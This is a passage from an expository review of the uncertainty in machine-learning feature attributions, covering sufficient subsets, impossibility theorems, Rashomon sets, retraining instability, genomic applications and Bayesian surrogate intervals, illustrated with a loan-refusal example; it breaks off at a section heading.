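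When SuSiE returns the credible set {1, 2}, it means that at least one of the two variables probably has an effect, but the data don't clearly show which. It does not mean that either variable could produce the outcome alone. A lender that used the same format to report two redundant inputs, either of which was enough to produce the decision, would mislead the applicant, even if the probability was well calibrated.

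### Sets of inputs that are enough on their own

Some methods describe redundancy directly by looking for several sets of inputs, each of which is enough for the decision. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call these sufficient input subsets. They start with a threshold that the model's output must reach for a decision, and they mask an input by replacing it with its average value. The subsets have to meet three conditions:

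- Each subset reaches the threshold when the method masks all other inputs.
- No smaller part of the subset reaches it.
- The inputs outside all the subsets do not reach it together.

Checking every combination would take too long, so the algorithm works backwards. It masks inputs one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least, until all are masked. It then restores them in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold again. The restored inputs form the first subset. The algorithm masks that subset permanently and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until they can no longer bring the output to the threshold.

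This gives two subsets, {income} and {ratio}, for the lender's "or" rule and one subset, {income, ratio}, for the "and" rule. The output therefore differs between the rules and doesn't imply that redundant inputs are irrelevant.

Carter and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews. In one review, it found three separate groups of words, each enough for the network to predict a positive aroma rating. They also tested networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA, using 422 data sets with known binding patterns. The subsets matched these patterns more closely than the inputs selected by rival methods did. This is useful evidence because the patterns came from outside the networks, although it assumes the networks had learned the correct biology.

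The subsets cannot overlap, which keeps the output short but loses some alternatives. Camburu and colleagues consider a model that rates the taste of a beer from the review "Tastes good, refreshing." Either {"Tastes", "good"} or {"Tastes", "refreshing"} is enough for the rating. Once the algorithm has found one of these subsets, it cannot find the other, because both contain "Tastes".

This limitation also shows how sufficient subsets differ from credible sets. In the four-variable example from fine-mapping, the credible sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} mean "(1 or 2) and (3 or 4)", but as sufficient subsets they would mean "(1 and 2) or (3 and 4)". Suppose a model's actual rule were "(1 or 2) and (3 or 4)", with all four inputs present. The minimal sufficient subsets would be {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Carter and colleagues' algorithm would return only two of them, such as {1, 3} and {2, 4},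 so a reader would not learn that {1, 4} is also enough. Shapley values would be ¼ for each input, and leave-one-out would give each input zero.

Redundancy of this sort occurs in image classifiers, but how common it appears depends on the definition. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 images into 49 patches. They searched for minimal groups of patches that kept the network's confidence at 90% or more of its level on the full image. About 80% of images had a group of ten patches or fewer. With their widest search, 18% of images had two or more groups with no patch in common, and 79% had only one. They also report an average of almost two groups per image, which does not fit these percentages. When they allowed groups to share one patch, 31% of images had two to five groups.

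Several explanations can reveal errors that a single one would hide. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a photograph that a network labelled "tennis racket". Three regions of the photograph were each enough to produce that label. Two included part of the racket, but the third contained only part of the player's shorts, and the network was slightly more confident about it (0.25 compared with about 0.23). Someone who saw only the first explanation could conclude that the network recognised rackets.

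There is also some evidence that people understand models better when they are shown several sufficient regions. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which participants predicted how a network would respond to partly covered images. Their accuracy was 57% without diagrams of these regions and 86% with them. Ordinary saliency maps did not help significantly. The diagrams also showed how the network's confidence fell when a patch was missing, which was close to what participants had to predict, so the multiple regions may not account for the whole improvement.

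A subset is shown to be sufficient only for the chosen form of masking. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a small region of a photograph was enough for a classifier to label it "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from the photograph changed the label to a kind of newt. Masking can also produce inputs unlike any in the training data, an objection that critics also make to marginal Shapley values. The subsets may not make sense to people either. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that networks classified small images confidently with 95% of the pixels masked, although people could recognise nothing in the remaining pixels.

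A stricter definition avoids the dependence on masking. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), a set of inputs is a sufficient reason only if the decision would stay the same whatever values the other inputs took. But a decision can have too many sufficient reasons to list. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for a fairly shallow decision tree.

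### A limit on what scores can show

The applicant probably wants to know whether a higher income would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many attribution scores cannot reliably answer such questions. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
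- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, it gives each input the score that the input's own function would receive alone.

Marginal Shapley values have both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the case. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense when inputs are correlated. For f = x₁ they gave x₁ a score of 0.55, although x₁ would get 1 if it were the only input. The theorem therefore does not apply to them directly, but they may not do any better.

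To state the theorem, fix one case, one input and an interval around that input's current value. Choose any two descriptions of how the output might change as the input moves across the interval, such as "it rises" and "it falls", each given as an exact curve. There are two assumptions:

1. The input can take values beyond both ends of the interval, and the baseline gives some probability to values just outside it.
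2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For each curve, it must include every model that follows the curve inside the interval, whatever the other inputs are, and that is continuous and made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now consider any rule that uses only the scores to guess which curve the model follows. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct guess among models that follow the first curve, and its sensitivity is the lowest among models that follow the second. The theorem states that, for any complete and linear method,

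specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss also reaches 1, because it is right half the time in both cases. The scores are therefore no better than guessing in the worst case.

A model that depends only on income shows why. The two properties require the score for income to equal the model's output for this applicant minus its average output over the baseline. If the predicted risk is 0.6 for the applicant and 0.4 on average, the score is 0.2. Two models could share these figures but disagree on whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the applicant's predicted risk, because differences in their predictions at incomes far from the applicant's can keep the averages equal. The score correctly compares the applicant with the average, but it does not show how the predicted risk would change with a small change in income.

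The methods covered by the theorem do meet the two requirements, and the theorem limits what users can infer from those methods' scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so real models might be easier to explain.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. On both questions, Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data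 but were no better than guessing on images.

Several options remain. If the model is linear, the scores recover its behaviour exactly. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient answers the question by definition. Anyone with access to the model can also run it repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed if the output can never change by more than L times the change in the input. To detect whether moving one input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, they try n random values in that range. This test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is at least

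1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting an effect. But testing redundant inputs one at a time fails however many runs the lender uses. The lender has to change them together, and the number of runs needed then grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a joint test of ten inputs needs about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance.

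## Why attributions change when the model is retrained

A lender that retrains its model may get almost the same predictions as before but a different main reason for refusing the same applicant. Running each model on altered applications would show how that model's predictions change, but not whether the main reason would stay the same if the lender retrained again.

### How training chooses among correlated inputs

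If income and the debt-to-income ratio predict default about equally well, how the attribution is divided between them depends partly on the type of model.

The lasso often keeps only one of two near-identical inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* treats it as keeping exactly one input from any correlated group, which makes that input infinitely more important than the rest. This assumption is too strong for inputs that are correlated but not identical. If two inputs have equal effects and a correlation of 0.9, a lasso with a moderate penalty and unlimited data will keep both and give them equal coefficients. In smaller samples, random error can make one coefficient larger than the other.

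Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees and fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. At each split, the algorithm picks the input that reduces the error most. When two inputs are almost equally good, the choice depends on tiny differences, such as which rows the algorithm happened to sample for that tree. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the first choice then reinforces itself. Once a tree has split on income, the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to split on income too.

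To test this, they simulated five equally important inputs with correlations of 0.9 and measured how much of the group's total importance went to the top one. Its share grew steadily as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees. The growth is good evidence that long series of trees concentrate the credit, but the cause is less certain. Averaging separate models would even out arbitrary choices whatever caused them. In the simplest linear case, the proposed cause should even have the opposite effect. After one step uses income to explain part of the outcome, the remaining errors are less correlated with income than with the ratio, so the next step should use the ratio.

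A random forest trains its trees independently. Some splits use income and others use the ratio, and with enough trees, two equally useful inputs get nearly equal credit.

A neural network starts from random weights, and training adjusts them gradually. If the initial weights happen to respond more strongly to income, the trained network may rely more on income as well. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares networks with boosted trees on a data set of 30 tumour measurements, which form 435 pairs. It counts a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models disagree with the majority about which measurement is more important. Among 20 networks with different starting weights, 87% of the pairs were unstable. The figure for boosted trees was 37%, or 23% when all the models had the same training and test data. The Shapley values for the networks were estimates from random samples, so the paper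 also reports 20 recalculations for one fixed network. Only 11% of the pairs were unstable in that test, so most of the disagreement came from retraining.

### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as all the models in a class with expected error at most ε above that of a reference model. The analyst chooses the class, the reference model and ε.

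Take two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.99, and let the outcome be

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + e,

where the noise e has variance 1. The best model, f = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, has an average squared error of 1. A model that uses only one of the inputs, f = x₁ or f = x₂, has an error of 1 + 0.5(1 − 0.99), or 1.005. With an ε of 0.005, all three models belong to the Rashomon set. If the correlation were 0.5, the one-input models would have an error of 1.25, and the same ε would exclude them.

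Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on an input by scrambling that input across people and dividing the new error by the original error. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the input. In the example, the reliance on x₁ is 1 for f = x₂, 1.5 for the best model and about 3 for f = x₁. The range of reliance over the Rashomon set, which they call model class reliance, therefore runs from 1 or lower to about 3 or higher. Someone who trained only one of these models could conclude that x₁ was essential or irrelevant, depending on which model it was.

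Researchers can also use the range to learn about a model they cannot run. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They fitted a flexible class of models to published COMPAS scores and calculated how much any accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and unrecorded proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate imitation relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does.

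Separate ranges for each input don't show how a model's reliance on one input depends on its reliance on another. In the example, x₁ and x₂ have the same range, but a model that ignores one must rely heavily on the other. Separate PIPs have the same weakness. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) instead records each good model's reliance on all the inputs together, which shows the trade-off.

The Rashomon set depends on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 new samples with replacement from an artificial data set of 124 observations. The number of models in the Rashomon set varied from ten to more than 10,000. In one sample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means unimportant, so some good models did not rely on it. In another sample, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied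 on it.

Their remedy is to combine the samples:

1. Draw a new sample from the data with replacement.
2. Find every model in the class that is within ε of the best one on that sample.
3. Record how the input's importance is distributed across those models.
4. Repeat many times and average the distributions.

This is practical for small decision trees because software can now list the whole Rashomon set. Donnelly and colleagues used the method to look for genes that predict the amount of HIV in infected people's T cells. It highlighted *LINC00486*, a gene that researchers had not previously studied in connection with HIV.

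The result describes the share of good models that give an input a particular importance, although it looks like a probability distribution for that importance. An analyst who chose another model class or another ε would get different shares. To draw conclusions about the process that generated the data, Donnelly and colleagues assume that a model with nearly the same errors as that process also gives each input nearly the same importance. This assumption fails when two inputs are exact copies, because a model that uses the wrong copy makes the same errors as one that uses the right copy.

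### Why no ranking can satisfy everyone

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by the same three researchers who studied boosting, concerns rankings of inputs by their overall importance in a model. It defines three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever model the training produces.
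- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties. (Bilodeau and colleagues used the same word for scores that add up to the difference from a baseline.)

The theorem has one condition, which is that two of the possible models give some pair of inputs opposite orders. Suppose that income has the larger attribution in model A and the ratio has the larger one in model B. The proof is by contradiction:

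1. A complete ranking must put one of the two inputs first. Say it is income.
2. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for model B.
3. If the ranking is faithful to model B, the ratio must come first.

The last two statements contradict each other. The same contradiction arises with model A if the ranking starts with the ratio, so no ranking can have all three properties.

Correlation makes opposite orders common among equally accurate models, although the proof does not use it. If income and the ratio were interchangeable in the population, swapping their roles in a model that favoured income would give an equally accurate model that favoured the ratio. A training procedure with no built-in preference between the two would produce each order half the time.

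Real inputs are rarely interchangeable. Let Δ be the mean of the difference between two inputs' attributions across retrained models, and σ its standard deviation. If the differences are roughly normal, a retrained model reverses the usual order with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), which is 16% when Δ = σ and 2% when Δ = 2σ.

Conditional Shapley values do not avoid the problem. In the last section's example, they differed only slightly between f = x₁ and f = x₂, but the ranking still reversed.

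The researchers verified the proof in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer. The central theorem assumes only the opposite orders, but many of their other results rest on further axioms, 16 in total. One such result is that boosting gives the favoured input 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of a neighbour with correlation ρ. It assumes that an input's attribution is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that this number follows a particular formula. At a correlation of 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.3, but in simulations the ratio of split counts was about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. The formula for the ratio does follow from the axioms, as the check in Lean confirms, but the simulations show that the axioms describe real boosting poorly. The researchers add a correction fitted to the data and advise readers to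 treat such bounds as rough.

### How often rankings change

To find out how common the problem is, they surveyed 77 public data sets. They trained 20 boosted models on each, changing only the random seed, and looked at pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two inputs' importance in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

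One unstable pair is an easy criterion to meet, especially for a data set with hundreds of pairs, and both inputs in the pair may hardly matter. The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair with a true reversal rate of 10%. But false positives also accumulate across pairs. The researchers calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If a data set had 50 such pairs and they behaved independently, at least one would exceed it about 98% of the time. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but not that most published rankings are wrong.

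High correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In the tumour data, two measurements of size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons, close to the maximum of 50%. In data on 32,581 loans from LendingClub, three pairs of inputs had correlations between 0.5 and 0.86, but their order stayed stable because one input in each pair was clearly more important. In the paper's simulated credit data, income and the debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but changed places only 8% of the time, far less often than in the introductory example, where each comes first in about half the models.

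Instability can still affect many applicants. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, income came from five correlated sources, such as salary, bonuses and overtime. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models was used. Salary and bonuses swapped most often, and a lender could avoid that swap by reporting both as "income".

Retraining changes nothing if the procedure has no random element and the data stay the same. With random sampling of rows and columns switched off, 50 boosted models gave identical rankings, but 45 pairs became unstable when each model was trained on a different random 80% of the data. A lender that fixes its random seed will therefore get reproducible explanations until it updates its data.

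### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy is to train about 25 models, average their attributions, and report a tie when the average does not clearly separate two inputs. In one simulation with correlations of 0.9, single models put correlated inputs in the opposite order in 19% of comparisons, and averages of 25 models did so in about 4%.

The simplest form of averaging changes only the random seed between models. Caraker and colleagues also propose DASH, which trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, and averages up to 30 that rely on different inputs. On simulated data with correlations of 0.9, both methods had a stability of about 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings every time. A standard single model scored 0.96, and a very large one, with about as many trees as all 200 models together, scored 0.94. The differences were larger on the tumour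 data, where stability was 0.38 for the single model, 0.86 for simple averaging and 0.93 for DASH. But DASH selects models for their variety, so its average may not be typical of the models a lender's ordinary training would produce.

How many models an analyst needs depends on the pair. For the average to have the wrong order no more than 5% of the time, the number must be at least

2.71 × σ²/Δ².

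Averaging attributions over 25 models works only if the average difference between two inputs' attributions is at least a third of its standard deviation. For the two measurements of tumour size, the formula gives about 120 models, and averages over 25 still put the measurements in different orders 30% of the time. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that the disagreement vanished with 50 models, but only 50 had been trained, so there was no second average to compare.

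The average difference is almost never exactly zero, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. The rule is to divide the average difference by its standard error and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. A tie means that no difference has been detected, and training more models might reveal one.

Averaging over seeds also leaves the sample unchanged. By chance, one of two interchangeable inputs will usually predict default slightly better in a given set of customers, and the average over enough models will favor that input. Another lender with different customers could get the opposite result just as consistently. The resampling that Donnelly and colleagues use accounts for this variation between samples.

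Even a stable average can hide differences between the models. If half the models use only income and half use only the ratio, the average credit is the same as if every model used both equally. The analyst should keep the individual models' scores, which distinguish these two cases.

The researchers also prove that any method producing a fixed ranking from the models' attributions must either be unstable or report ties. Their theorem does not cover methods that return probabilities, confidence intervals or sets, so it does not rule out reporting "income or the ratio" as a set of candidates.

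### Should different models have different explanations?

A critic could reply that attributions should change when retraining changes which inputs the model relies on. If one model relies on income and another on the ratio, an accurate explanation should attribute predictions to income in the first and to the ratio in the second, so an unchanged ranking would be wrong about at least one of them.

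The critic is right when the question is what this fitted model uses. The refused applicant is asking about the model that made the decision, so other models the lender might have trained are irrelevant. *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests that the lender's notice could name income and the ratio as joint primary factors, based on an average over 25 models. The CFPB's official interpretation requires the notice to accurately describe the factors actually scored, and this notice would not do so if the model in use relied only on income.

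The same applies to an audit for discrimination. The researchers argue that an auditor who uses one model's attributions to check for reliance on a stand-in for race is in effect tossing a coin. That warning is fair if the auditor is judging the lender's training procedure, but an auditor concerned with the model in use can test that model directly.

The reply fails when someone uses a model to learn about something else. A medical researcher who reports that tumour perimeter predicts cancer better than tumour area is making a claim about tumours, and one model is not enough to support that claim if retraining reverses that ranking. One model is also not enough for an applicant who wants to know which reason is likely to count next year. Both need to know which inputs other equally accurate models would use, and one model's attribution is only one observation of that.

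The paper separates explanations of one model from explanations of a class of models, and proposes averaging across models for the second. For debugging a model in use, it recommends that model's own attributions, with a warning about instability. Neither kind of explanation shows what causes the outcome, because every model in the average might rely on the same non-causal input.

### Networks trained on genotypes

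Geneticists who train neural networks on people's DNA variants usually hope to learn about causes. A network can represent interactions between variants that the standard one-at-a-time tests may miss, but it does not directly list the variants responsible. Attribution methods can provide that list.

Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deep interpretability for GWAS* using simulated data, so they knew which SNPs affected the trait. They generated 20 data sets, each with 10,000 people and 10,000 SNPs, ten of which affected a yes-or-no trait. They trained small networks to predict the trait, with a lasso-style penalty that encouraged each network to use few SNPs. They scored the SNPs with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity for one person with its activity for a reference input, here the average genotype, and traces the difference in output back to the inputs. They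 averaged the absolute value of each SNP's score over people and took the ten SNPs with the highest averages as the network's candidates.

They trained the chosen design for each setting on five data sets, five times each with different seeds. On average, the top ten SNPs included 64% to 70% of the causal SNPs, depending on the setting. The list and the true set each had ten SNPs, so 30% to 36% of the listed SNPs had no effect.

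Two networks that differed only in their random seed identified different numbers of causal SNPs. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a network can rely on different subsets of highly correlated SNPs, and that researchers should repeat the training before trusting the scores. Their evidence for this explanation is limited. One network was slightly better than the other, with a validation loss of 0.25 compared with 0.31. The simulated SNPs were correlated only because variant frequencies differed by ancestry, and there were no blocks of neighbouring SNPs inherited together. The true effect sizes were drawn from a normal distribution around zero, so some of the ten causal SNPs probably had effects too weak for any method to find.

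They also trained networks on real data from 413,173 people in UK Biobank, using 336,814 variants on chromosome 10. For diabetes and for a measure of long-term blood sugar, the highest DeepLIFT scores were in the same places as the strongest associations in a standard study. This is some evidence that the networks found the right regions, but it does not show that they identified the right variants within them.

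In *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024) trained ten networks with different seeds on 290,522 SNPs. The task was to distinguish 1,814 people with schizophrenia or related disorders from 7,325 controls in the Estonian Biobank. They scored the SNPs by integrated gradients, averaged the scores over the ten networks, and reduced the average for SNPs that scored highly in only a few of them. Different networks often picked different members of a correlated group, so the researchers counted SNPs with a squared correlation above 0.5 as one signal. Otherwise, networks that had found the same region could have appeared to disagree.

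To judge significance, Yelmen and colleagues trained another ten networks on shuffled diagnoses and used the resulting scores to estimate what chance alone would produce. In simulations with real genotypes and artificial traits, the method usually made fewer false discoveries than standard tests, but it also found fewer true signals. The simulations test whether the method finds the right region, because they counted a discovery as correct if it lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a causal SNP, a distance that typically covers about 20 SNPs on either side.

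On the real data, the networks pointed to seven regions. The strongest, on chromosome 11, overlaps a region that earlier studies had linked to bipolar disorder, which is genetically close to schizophrenia. Standard tests on the same people found nothing significant, and their highest-ranked positions did not overlap with the networks'. Yelmen and colleagues suggest that the networks may have detected interactions. But the networks predicted the diagnosis slightly less well than logistic regression did, so some of the regions could easily be false discoveries. Replication in another biobank would help settle this.

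Fine-mapping is even harder in bacteria because they reproduce by copying themselves and pass on their whole genome together. Linkage disequilibrium can therefore extend across the entire genome. A variant that causes antibiotic resistance may be strongly correlated with distant variants, so grouping neighbouring variants would miss some of the other candidates.

James, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Genome Phenotype Prediction with Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with 4,140 samples of *Staphylococcus aureus*. Their data record the presence or absence of about 1.2 million stretches of DNA and resistance to 16 antibiotics. Across all 16 drugs, the known causes of resistance are only 61 genes and 82 mutations. With so many correlated inputs and so few samples, very different models can fit equally well. James and colleagues warn that Shapley values will tend to highlight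 DNA that is merely correlated with resistance.

They also cite earlier work in which removing every known causal variable from a model made no meaningful difference to its accuracy. A Rashomon set for such data can include models that use none of the known causes. Averaging over the set would make the ranking more stable, but that ranking could consistently put the wrong DNA at the top.

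## Intervals, stability guarantees and groups of inputs

Averaging over retrained models still gives only one number per input. Other methods add an interval to each score, test a selection of inputs as a whole, or report groups of inputs. These methods address different kinds of uncertainty, but few address uncertainty about which of two correlated inputs matters.

### Intervals around each score

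LIME, a popular local surrogate method, fits its linear model to the outputs for randomly altered versions of the case, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same case can produce different scores.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put an interval around each coefficient. Their method, BayesLIME, needs only a case and a model that the analyst can run. It assumes that the output for an altered version z is

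y = φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + ε,

where zᵢ is 1 if the version keeps input i and 0 if it changes it, and φᵢ is the input's score. The error ε has variance σ²/π(z), where π(z) is the weight for closeness, so distant versions count for less. With a normal prior on the scores, ordinary Bayesian regression gives a 95% credible interval for each one. A sister method, BayesSHAP, uses weights that turn the coefficients into Shapley values.

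In an example from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, 100 altered versions gave overlapping intervals, and no input was clearly the most important. With 2,000 versions, the intervals were narrower, and sex was clearly the most important input.

Slack and colleagues also calculate how many runs an analyst needs. For an interval that extends a distance W on either side of the score, the total is about

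N = 4s² / [π̄ × (W/1.96)²],

where s² is the surrogate's average squared error and π̄ is the average weight. Halving the interval takes four times as many runs. With unlimited runs its width falls to zero, and the error term then shows only how badly a straight line fits the model. The interval therefore covers the uncertainty from running the model too few times, which a lender can remove by running it more.

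Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a low income or a high debt ratio, and an applicant has both problems. BayesLIME would make versions of the application by randomly replacing neither, one or both of these inputs with acceptable values. If all versions have equal weight and the surrogate has an intercept, both scores approach 0.5, and about 380 runs narrow both intervals to roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The scores, the intervals and the surrogate's average error would be the same if the lender refused only applicants with both problems. Even with accurate intervals, then, the applicant can't tell whether fixing one problem would be enough.

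The intervals do not reflect correlation in the data either. BayesLIME switches inputs on and off independently, and Slack and colleagues note that the variance is similar for every input. Two almost identical measures of debt would get intervals about as narrow as those for two unrelated inputs.

Another method, CXPlain, trains a second model to produce the explanations. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) compares it with BayesLIME, using 95% intervals that CXPlain derives by resampling. Those intervals describe uncertainty in the second model, so they also don't measure uncertainty about which input matters.

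### Choosing better test cases

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, keep the Bayesian surrogate but choose the altered versions more carefully. Their program, EAGLE, works as follows:

1. Run the model on 10 random versions of the case and fit the surrogate.
2. Generate 1,000 candidate versions and calculate π(z) × zᵀVz for each, where V is the covariance matrix of the coefficients, apart from the factor σ².
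3. Run the model on the ten candidates with the highest values and refit the surrogate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the total reaches 500 runs.

The term zᵀVz is large for versions that test inputs whose coefficients are still uncertain, and π(z) keeps the versions close to the case. BayesLIME's selection rule is similar but does not account for how close a new version is to the case.

Chugh and colleagues tested EAGLE on 50 cases from each of six data sets. They explained each case several times and compared the lists of the five highest-ranked inputs. They divided the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists that share four of their five inputs score 0.67.

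| Data set | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German Credit | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Adult Income | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| MAGIC (telescope signals) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

EAGLE was more stable than both in every case, although other variants of LIME did better on COMPAS (0.83) and ImageNet (0.92).

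EAGLE also needed 310 to 390 runs to shrink the surrogate's uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the measure depends only on V, which EAGLE's rule is designed to shrink. V depends on which versions the program tests, not on the model's outputs, so it would be just as small for a model that the surrogate fits badly. A better test is whether the signs and ranks of the scores stay the same when the method is repeated. By that test, EAGLE needed 60 to 240 runs to match BayesLIME's 500.

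EAGLE and BayesLIME are much slower than LIME, however. With 500 runs each, an explanation for COMPAS took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with LIME. Unless the model is slow or expensive to run, an analyst could give LIME many more runs instead. None of these measures tests whether the 95% intervals are calibrated.

### Maps of disagreement between models

An analyst can see how attributions vary between models by drawing a saliency map for each member of an ensemble. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Chakraborty and colleagues that does this with Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values. For each image, the method produces a map of each region's average score across the ensemble and a map of the variance. A region with a high average and a low variance is important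 to nearly all the networks. A high variance means the region's importance differs between networks.

These maps cover variation between models, but they don't show which inputs can replace each other. Suppose half the networks in an ensemble give income a score of 1 and the debt ratio 0, and the other half do the reverse. Each input's score has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. In a second ensemble, half the networks give both inputs 1 and the other half give both 0. The averages and variances are the same, but the inputs substitute for each other only in the first ensemble.

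The covariance between the scores would distinguish the two cases, since it is −0.25 in the first and 0.25 in the second. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, too many to draw. The analyst would have to keep the individual maps or group the pixels first.

Jeong and colleagues' maps show where a network lacks evidence and where its evidence conflicts. Their network assigns an amount of evidence to each of K classes, and they measure the lack of evidence as K/(K + total evidence). With ten classes and 90 units of evidence, this is 0.1 whether all the evidence supports one class or half of it supports another. A second measure, for conflict, distinguishes these cases. It only covers conflict between possible labels for the image, so neither map would show that two regions are alternative grounds for the same label.

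### Stability guarantees

A lender might also ask how well an explanation holds up when the model sees a little more of the application. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) select some of a case's inputs, such as the top quarter by attribution score, mask the rest and record the model's prediction. The selection is "hard stable" at radius r if restoring up to r masked inputs never changes that prediction. Its stability rate is the share of these restorations that leave the prediction unchanged.

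In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from only the patches of a photograph that LIME selected. Restoring three more patches changed the label to "coral reef", much as extra pixels changed the ladybug's label to "newt".

Checking every addition is rarely possible. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves 529,544 ways to restore up to three. They therefore try random additions and use the share that preserve the prediction as an estimate of the stability rate. The estimate is within ε of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples is at least

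ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε and δ both at 0.1, this comes to 150 samples, however large the model is and however many inputs it has.

Even if all 150 sampled additions preserve the prediction, this does not prove hard stability. We can be 90% confident that at most 1.5% of all additions would change the prediction, but with up to three restored patches, that could still be about 8,000 additions.

An earlier method gives a firm stability guarantee, but only for an averaged version of the original model. This version averages the original model's predictions over many randomly masked copies of the input, keeping each feature with probability λ. The guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) added features, or two when λ is 0.25, and such heavy masking makes the averaged model less accurate. The guarantee would also be of little use to an applicant whose refusal came from the original model. The sampling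 method works directly on any model. Jin and colleagues also found that mild averaging, with λ at 0.5 or above, often made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy.

Jin and colleagues tested selections from four attribution methods on 2,000 images and 10,653 short texts from Twitter. For the image models, LIME and SHAP selections had the highest stability rates, and all four methods did better than random selections. For the language model RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on how the analyst masks inputs and on keeping the top quarter.

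The uncertainty here comes from trying only some of the possible additions to one fixed model. Under the lender's "or" rule, {income} and {ratio} each have a stability rate of 1. An applicant given one of these explanations, with its guarantee, would not learn about the other.

The stability rate also compares predictions only with the prediction from the selected inputs. A selection could have a high rate even if it leads to a different decision from the full application, so the lender has to check separately that the selection reproduces the refusal.

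### Scores for groups

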